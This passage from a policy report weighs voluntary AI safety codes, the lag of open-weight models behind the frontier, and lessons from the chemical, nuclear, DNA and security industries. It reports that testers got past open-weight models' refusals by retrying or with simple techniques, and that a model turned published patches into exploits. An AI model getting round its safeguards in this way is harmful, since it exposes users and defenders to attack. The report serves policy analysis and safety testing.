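| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber tests combined | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
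| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, on release day | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 175 for Ergo |

The lag also depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November trial by a security company in which two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws. The trial did not include the models that American firms reserve for trusted defenders.

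Writing an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break in, is harder than finding the flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made a large advance in writing exploits. When GLM-5.2 came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing exploits.

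That was in July. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which may want customers to distrust its competitor Zhipu. Lee and Barry have no such interest, and their estimate is only a month or two longer than Fasano and colleagues' five months.

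### How a capability reaches other developers

Capabilities most commonly spread through published methods. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers everywhere now build on it. Followers also save money because they needn't repeat the leaders' failed experiments. They still need skill to use what they read, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Zhipu's own skill as the simplest explanation for the company's success. Its GLM models date back to a Tsinghua University group in 2021, so their developers have worked on such systems for longer than almost anyone else.

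In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca for less than $600. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The developer of a closed model can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but may struggle to tell a rival's questions from a customer's. However, a distilled model can lack some of the original's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be why an earlier Kimi model did poorly on exploits in a joint British and American test.

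Theft could reduce the lag to almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Most of the codes ask developers to protect their weights, and doing so also gives defenders more time before capabilities spread.

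Cheaper computing spreads capabilities even when nobody copies anything. Training is becoming more efficient, which is a problem for compute caps, and small models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

The cost of each attempt also matters, because attackers can keep trying. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The testing company Vals found a similar difference in November, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model met 81% of the goals in simulated break-ins at $17 to $46 an attempt, while a DeepSeek model met 73% at $2 to $3.

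Releasing a model's weights gives everyone the finished model, so the other ways capabilities spread matter less. Developers and customers both have good reasons to favor open weights. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its data private and know that nobody will change the model without warning. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

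### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer that doesn't release its model's weights can respond to misuse by banning the user, tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model. AISI points out that releasing the weights permanently removes these options, because anyone can keep a copy, run it in private and pass it on. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often train it to stop refusing. Even without retraining, AISI overcame V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again a few times. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models that had safeguards in place.

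If a closed developer breaks a code, a regulator or an angry customer can press it to switch the model off. Fining an open-weight developer for a breach may deter its next release, but copies of the model it has already released remain in use. The developer can still lose L and F in the compliance inequality, g ≤ p(L + F), but catching the breach late can't stop the harm, so checks on open-weight models have to come before release.

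A developer also cannot undo an honest mistake once it has released a model's weights. It may test the model carefully and stay within its safety framework, and someone may still find a way to make the model far more dangerous after release. Dennison said that the largest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around a model, not from the choice of model. Further training can also improve a model a good deal. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes every gain to later training. In principle, anyone who had already downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights could have tried to make similar gains, given enough skill and computing power.

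According to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu did delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights to finish its safety work. That was the right time for restraint, though later results from Fasano and colleagues suggest the safety work achieved little.

### Whether defenders have enough time

Suppose the lag is ℓ months and defenders need d months to prepare after a capability appears at the frontier. If d is larger than ℓ, attackers have the capability for d − ℓ months before the defences are ready.

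Suppose every leading developer follows its code of conduct perfectly, and defenders need six months to prepare for a new capability. If other developers catch up after four months, society is unprotected for two months, but if they take seven, defenders finish with a month to spare. Both lags are within the range researchers have measured, so the same code could be adequate for one capability and inadequate for another. Forecasting helps as much as delay does. If defenders foresee the capability and start two months early, they are ready in time even in the four-month case, without any change in the developers' behaviour.

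Nobody has measured d well, but events after Mythos Preview give some idea of it for cyber attacks. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a paper on 13 of the firms with access. The paper estimates that their disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% (36 more a month per firm, on a base of 29) relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not join, but by only about 40% relative to other large firms outside China. The smaller figure is probably the better guide because Anthropic chose the participants, and even that figure may partly reflect that choice.

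Defenders then have to fix the flaws and get the fixes to users. Firefox's developers publish a security fix in the browser's code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker can use that interval. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. So even a defender who finds a flaw first can expose users to attack by publishing the fix too long before delivering it.

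In October 2026, about six months after Mythos Preview, so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes reports that emergency responders were strained, but takes this as a sign that the system was working. This is a fair point, since defenders are supposed to find and disclose flaws. But their work was still unfinished when GLM-5.3 was already available, which suggests that d was longer than ℓ for at least some organisations.

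### How many developers have to keep the promise

One developer's release is enough to make an open-weight capability available to everyone. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping a promise not to release a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 74% (0.95⁶) with six developers and 36% (0.95²⁰) with twenty. For a 90% chance that all twenty comply, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

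Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If one release makes others more willing to follow, breaches will tend to cluster. If each developer is still just as reliable, clustering makes it more likely that nobody breaks the code, but it also means more releases when somebody does. The calculation also assumes that every developer can build the dangerous model and has promised not to release it.

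Some open-weight developers have made such promises. Zhipu, Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates have all published model weights, and all accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024. Amazon also accepted them but did not sign the White House Accord. Google and OpenAI signed the Accord and publish some open-weight models alongside their closed ones. But neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models in early December, is among the original Seoul signatories or the signatories of the Accord or the Paris Call.

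In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other firms signed a code of safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to test models for risks, set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments are voluntary, but the Chinese government has other ways to influence developers, since many public AI services must register with it before launch. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with the consultancy Concordia AI.

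Academic scientists have been most organised in protein design, where AI can propose new proteins for medicine and perhaps new toxins. In March 2024 more than 90 researchers signed a pledge to assess the risks of their AI systems, report worrying research and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. They signed as individuals, so the pledge doesn't bind their universities or colleagues.

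Codes therefore reach beyond closed American developers. But Zhipu's promise did not prevent it from releasing GLM-5.3, and the release did not necessarily break that promise, since the Seoul text lets each firm set its own thresholds. Some rules do not cover open-weight models at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risks apparently covered only certain closed models.

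### Slow defences, leading firms and scarce supplies

Some harms have no quick defence. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, and they drew on decades of earlier research. With a lag of seven months, a similar effort would finish four months too late, even before counting the time needed to vaccinate people. If a defence takes three years, a code that extends the lag from four months to seven makes little difference. Someone who fears such a capability has more reason to want a lasting ban on its release, or a limit on building it, than to rely on adaptation.

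Toner concedes part of this. She doubts that society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also doesn't extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to something more capable than themselves. Stockpiling and disease monitoring can at least begin before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. She thought the period for preparing for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

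Leading developers also still influence how fast everyone else moves. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules, and that their decisions on releasing models directly affect the risk. The effect of the leaders' restraint depends on how much followers rely on them. Suppose followers normally match a new capability four months after the leaders release it, and defenders need six months from that release to prepare, which leaves them unprotected for two months. If the leaders delay release by two months and followers work independently, followers arrive on the same date as before, so the lag shrinks to two months and defenders are unprotected for four. If followers can only copy the leaders, they also arrive two months later, and the lag stays at four months.

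Kimi K3's weakness on exploits is some evidence that it copied leading models, though Zhipu may have developed its models independently, given its long experience. A rule that delays the leaders therefore works best if it slows wide release but gives defenders early access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its newest models when GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026. If such a debate also delays defenders' access, it wastes some of the time that restraint was supposed to provide.

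Hugging Face was in that position when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Cybernews quotes Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, as saying that Hugging Face turned to open-source models because it had no access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. The Next Web reports that one of these was GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Each claim seems right for some defenders. A technology company with skilled engineers gains a lot from a capable open-weight model, while a hospital may have nobody who can run one.

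Even after a model has spread, a few companies still control some of what people need to use it. The terabyte of weights in the earlier example would need at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people would have to rent time from a hosting company. Hosts can watch for attacks and close accounts, and governments can require them to verify customers' identities. These controls work less well once a model small enough for a home computer can do the same thing, which Epoch estimates takes a year or less. They would also need to cover hosts in both the United States and China. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, participants in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries examine whether the countries could cooperate against misuse by non-state actors.

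There are even fewer chip suppliers, but they can do little about chips they have already sold. DNA synthesis is a more durable checkpoint. Someone who gets instructions from an open-weight model for making a virus still needs the genetic material, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whichever model the customer used.

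## What codes did in other dual-use industries

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders under a voluntary code, so their record is some guide to what a code could do for AI. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and private security companies also have codes, and in 2025 a group of governments adopted one for the trade in commercial hacking tools. The evidence on these five industries is very uneven. Economists have compared thousands of American chemical plants, some covered by a code and some not, while the code on hacking tools is too new to have much of a record.

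### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that people who lived far from any plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes emerge in industries the public and government distrust.

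The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified which procedures and staff companies should have but set no level of performance. Members promised "ongoing" reductions in waste but chose their own targets, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met its target by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so.

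King and Lenox could test the programme because a separate law requires American factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked how each firm's plants compared with that figure from year to year.

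Firms that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They found no sign that membership helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at the members could easily have credited the code with the decline.

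King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined to hide their carelessness. If every member displays the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful firm from a careless one, and a careless firm can point to its membership after an accident. However, non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because the code drew public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the good the code did.

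Self-selection is the main difficulty with any such comparison. A firm that expects to struggle with pollution may join to get help, which would make the code look worse than it is. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) deals with this by predicting membership from facts that should affect a firm's decision to join but not a given plant's emissions. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

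In the published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year, so this increase would cancel about three and a half years of reductions. The draft used fewer plants and found increases of 7% to 9% in only some of its calculations. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

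The same two economists found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year.

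The difference may depend on who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, so a manager who learns a better safety procedure from another member has good reason to adopt it. Routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. In the compliance inequality, g ≤ p(L + F), the firm's gain g from ignoring the accident provisions may be close to zero or negative, in which case the code needs no penalty and only has to spread good advice.

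### What outside certification changed

In its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 it required every member to obtain certification from an outside body, as many critics had asked.

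Third-party certification made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. These results don't prove that the effect was exactly zero, but they give little support to what was the obvious remedy for a code without inspectors.

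The most likely reason is that the certifiers checked a company's management system, and a company can have excellent paperwork and still choose an unambitious emissions target. Andrew King is more hopeful about the programme's later years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he writes that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argues that effective programmes tend to combine impartial checks with an outside threat, either from campaigners or of government regulation. More than 150 companies took part in 2023, and 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* describes falls in certain emissions and in injury rates. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme caused those falls.

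### Chemical firms under a treaty with inspectors

Many of the same kinds of companies also have duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds them through national law. In Britain, about 350 organisations a year supply information on their chemicals and must admit international inspectors to check it, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). They mostly declare facts, such as how much of a listed chemical they made. Even a site that makes only ordinary organic chemicals can be inspected if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

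The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out five inspections in Britain in 2025, none of which left unresolved issues. Three were at sites making ordinary organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples for analysis at one of these. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records 200 inspections of chemical industry sites in 39 countries that year. Visits to any one company are rare. In Britain, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of ordinary organic chemicals. If each had a single site, three inspections a year would reach each of them about once in 22 years.

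This record looks far better than that of Responsible Care, but the treaty also has an easier task. Hardly any chemical company wants to make nerve gas, whereas every company can save money by spending less on pollution control. Clean inspections may be due as much to the firms' low temptation to cheat as to the inspectors.

Routine inspectors also visit declared sites, which helps little against a government determined to hide a programme. The OPCW is still trying to establish what Syria's former rulers concealed. Only 7 of the 26 questions it has raised about Syria's declarations since 2014 had been answered by March 2026. It also warned that rising costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 210 industry inspections planned for 2026.

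### Peer review among nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded that year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced people to inspect each plant against standards the industry has agreed on. A presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes these reviews as intrusive and comprehensive. It adds that INPO takes its findings to the chief executives and that all of them attend its annual conference, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

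The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal power over plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. The political scientist Joseph Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Insurers may add to the pressure. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

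The operators also have unusually strong reasons to care about each other's conduct. American law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at one plant causes damage beyond that plant's insurance. A second serious accident might also have turned the public against all of them. An older edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which lists 27 INPO members, gives this shared exposure as the motive for their commitment. With so few members, each could reasonably expect to notice if another fell behind.

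In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged the arrangement a surprising success, and the operating record fits his judgement. In 1980, safety systems detected a problem and automatically shut down a typical American reactor about seven times. By the end of the 1990s, this happened less than once a year.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join a programme at once, which leaves researchers with no outsiders for comparison. Even together, INPO and the NRC missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel over several years.

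Weak competition probably also helped. Most operators in INPO's early years were utilities with regional monopolies, and state regulators often let them recover the cost of safety work through their prices. A careless operator would not have taken customers from a careful one, so g was small.

Even so, the operators have not always welcomed the regulator. In 2017, when the NRC reviewed its engineering inspections, the industry proposed replacing them with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). An NRC working group had suggested cutting inspection hours by 8% to 15%. The law still makes the NRC responsible for checking that operators follow federal safety rules. The roles of the NRC and INPO have become so closely linked that the two organizations jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the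 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Several large suppliers of synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to check whether an order contains genetic material from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is high coverage for a voluntary code, but the figure is the industry's own estimate and does not measure how carefully each member screens orders.

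The remaining suppliers matter because a customer refused by one company can try another. Screening also costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Most customers are ordinary scientists who gain nothing directly from screening. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA could in time reduce the share of synthesis that goes through suppliers. Tests have also found that screening does not stop every order it should.

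Governments have mostly asked suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders without requiring it. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

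At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring every supplier to screen. Other laws restrict who may hold or export some dangerous pathogens, and can cover the pathogens' genetic material. But a supplier that ignored the consortium's code risked little beyond its reputation and its membership.

### Private security companies and their government clients

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. Three years later, governments, companies and campaigners agreed on the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. *AI Broke the Code* (Lubin, 2025) describes the code's 70 provisions, which cover matters such as the use of force, detention and incident reporting. An association certifies companies, monitors them and hears complaints.

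The association cannot compel a company to hand over evidence or impose a binding settlement on the parties to a dispute. Its main leverage comes from government procurement. The US State Department, for instance, has required membership from companies that bid for its large contracts to protect diplomats. Switzerland went further and legally required Swiss companies that provide security services abroad to join the code. A firm that depends on such clients could lose most of its income if it lost its membership. The risk is smaller for a firm that guards private mines or warehouses.

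Most of the available evidence is about who joined, which is a poor measure of how guards behave. More than 700 companies had signed the code by 2013. When the association opened that year, with fees and a plan for certification, only about 135 became founding members. Some of the original signatories may have closed or merged, but the drop suggests that many were willing to sign only while it didn't commit them to fees or certification. Lubin reports that the number of participating companies and states has declined significantly since then.

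The guards who fired in Nisour Square eventually faced criminal trials in the United States, which no code could have provided. Several were convicted, and Trump pardoned them at the end of his first term. Courts could punish the worst breach in the industry's recent history, but it took years and a president could cancel the punishment.

### The Pall Mall Process on hacking tools

Some companies sell governments software for breaking into phones and computers. Police can use it to investigate serious crimes, and repressive governments can use it to spy on journalists and dissidents. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with this market, and a group of states adopted a voluntary code of practice in April 2025.

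The code addresses states, although the process is also meant to involve companies. Pall Mall Process (2025) lists ways a government can influence the sellers. As a regulator, it can refuse an export licence when the buyer is likely to use a tool for repression. As a customer, it can check a company's human rights record and bar irresponsible companies from public contracts. It can also restrict the travel or finances of people who profit from abuse. A government that uses the tools itself should record who authorised each use and let a court or another independent body review the decision.

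This approach makes sense for an industry whose biggest customers are governments, because a company that ignores public criticism may still listen to a buyer. But the wording commits governments to little. More than a dozen of the listed practices begin with "exploring opportunities", including the one about barring companies from contracts, so a government could follow the code for years without barring any company.

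Governments want to keep commercial spyware from their enemies but often want to use it at home, and the worst customers have no reason to sign the Pall Mall code. The United States took stronger, legally binding action before the code existed. In 2021 it put the Israeli company NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, on an export blacklist, and in 2023 President Biden restricted federal agencies' use of commercial spyware that posed security or human rights risks.

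### Which features went with compliance

| Industry and code | Number of firms | Shared reputation | Outside inspection | Buyer or regulator that can exclude | Ease of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, Responsible Care | 130 to 180 members, among some 1,500 American firms | Strong | None at first; certifiers from 2005 | Weak, since firms can trade without joining | Moderate |
| Nuclear power, INPO | A few dozen at most | Very strong | INPO's teams, and the NRC's inspectors | Strong, since the NRC can close a plant | Very difficult |
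| Synthetic DNA, consortium code | Dozens of suppliers, in and outside the consortium | Fairly strong | Little | Limited; research funders could exclude non-screeners | Becoming easier |
| Private security, 2010 code | Hundreds signed, far fewer joined the association | Strong after 2007 | Monitoring without power to compel | Strong for government contractors, weak for others | Easy |
| Hacking tools, Pall Mall code | Many, including brokers and resellers | Weak, since much of the trade is secret | Little | Potentially strong, if governments act | Fairly easy for skilled people |

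The nuclear operators have the best record, but they also score best on all five features, so it is impossible to tell which features mattered. Perhaps the regulator was responsible for nearly all of their good record, or perhaps a few dozen monopolies with a common fear of accidents would have behaved well without a regulator. Five cases cannot establish a cause, especially when researchers have measured compliance differently in each. Emissions, reactor shutdowns and membership numbers are not comparable.

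The cases are more useful for showing what is not enough to make a code effective. A shared bad reputation persuaded chemical companies to write a code, but the code did not make their emissions fall faster. King and Lenox suggest that because the companies shared a public image, a trade association could protect them by improving that image without reducing pollution. Outside certification was not enough either, at least when companies faced no serious threat of exclusion and had no emissions target.

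The fall in chemical accidents is the best evidence for the view that codes can work alone. It suggests that voluntary rules can succeed where good practice mostly benefits the firm itself. The nuclear case and the chemical treaty fit the view that codes need law behind them, and the treaty's tonnage declarations also lend some support to limits on things inspectors can count. Even the research on Responsible Care depended on a law that made every plant report its emissions in pounds. DNA suppliers and hacking companies illustrate the worry about spread, since a customer refused by one DNA supplier can look for another source and a skilled employee can leave a hacking company to start a rival.

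### How far AI resembles each case

Like the chemical companies' promises, those AI developers made in the White House Accord specify procedures and staff but no level of safety. The accord's external auditors could have as little effect as the certifiers of 2005. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so a poor performer should be easier to spot. But no public register records their dangerous failures every year as the American register records emissions, so a researcher would struggle to repeat King and Lenox's study.

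The contrast between accidents and pollution may also apply to AI. A developer that protects its model weights from theft is protecting its own property, so shared security advice could spread quickly, as safety procedures did among chemical plants. Delaying a profitable release to protect other people is more like cutting emissions. A code may work well for security and badly for release decisions, and an average across all its promises would hide the difference.

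Supporters of self-regulation would most like to compare AI with nuclear power. A handful of companies lead AI development, and a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation on all. However, these companies compete fiercely, while the utilities mostly didn't. An engineer from one utility could inspect another's reactor without learning anything that would win its customers, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods could learn a great deal. Federal law also requires American reactor owners to hold an operating licence and share the cost of each other's accidents, but it doesn't require AI developers to hold a general licence to train a model and has no equivalent cost-sharing rule for them.

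DNA suppliers most resemble the AI developers who sell access to models on their own servers. Both can refuse a suspicious customer, and both may lose that customer to a less careful rival. The comparison does not hold for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Entry is also harder in AI, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a small DNA business.

Procurement gives governments some influence over AI companies, as it does over security contractors. That influence is probably weaker over the largest developers, which also sell to millions of consumers and businesses. Under the security code, companies should take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights. Lubin argues that an AI code should also cover how companies conceive, develop and train their systems, because engineers make many of the important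 decisions during design, long before anyone uses the system. The Accord already covers some of this, since its controls apply during training.

Hacking tools resemble AI models most in how easily they spread, because both are software that people can copy. The two markets also overlap, and the Pall Mall code warns that AI is likely to make intrusion tools more widely available. Governments could apply the code's method to AI fairly directly, by agreeing to buy only from developers that meet certain standards and to refuse export licences for the most dangerous models. They would face the same conflict of interest as with spyware, because their armies and intelligence agencies want the most capable models too.

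## Whether AI developers keep commitments that cost them

The four views on codes disagree first about whether a developer will act against its own interest because it promised to. Chemical companies seem to have adopted safety advice that saved them money and done less about harm to other people. AI developers have even less holding them to their promises. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from the courts' oversight of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and judged the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. If a developer keeps an expensive voluntary commitment, it may do so because it promised to, or because of self-interest, fear of regulation or public pressure.

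### What firms disclosed about their White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions, each worded from the original text of the eight commitments. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four questions about whether the firm empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

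A firm got a point on a question if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports, outside tests and anything firms published after 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of firm and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. Nearly all the others scored between 37% and 53%. Apple, which signed a year after the first firms, scored 13%. The individual scores average 52.5%, which Wang and colleagues give as 52% in the journal's abstract and 53% in an earlier version.

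Firms scored an average of 17% on protecting unreleased model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each got two points out of three. Wang and colleagues' results section gives the average as 22.9%, which doesn't fit the individual scores. For the average to be that high, the other two firms would need five of their six possible points between them. One of them would then have all three points, but they write that no firm did.

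Firms appear to have kept the promises that burdened them least. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also promotes those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, and half the firms scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

But these scores measure disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, asked firms to publish anything. A firm with excellent security would score zero if it published no description of it, and it might have good reason not to publish one, since the description could help a thief. So the 17% does not refute the idea that developers, like chemical companies, protect their own property well.

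A firm can also score well by publishing a good policy that it then ignores. Some points were easy to get. Firms averaged 92% for watermarks and other labels on AI-generated content, partly because those that make no images or sound got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations in that field, even though encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

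Knowing exactly what firms did would not show that they did it because they had signed. Many would have tested their models and paid for bug reports anyway. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to make clear what the firms changed. Nobody kept a record of AI developers before July 2023 comparable to the emissions register that King and Lenox used for chemical plants.

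### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) committed each signatory to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 firms had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. It gave six firms an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

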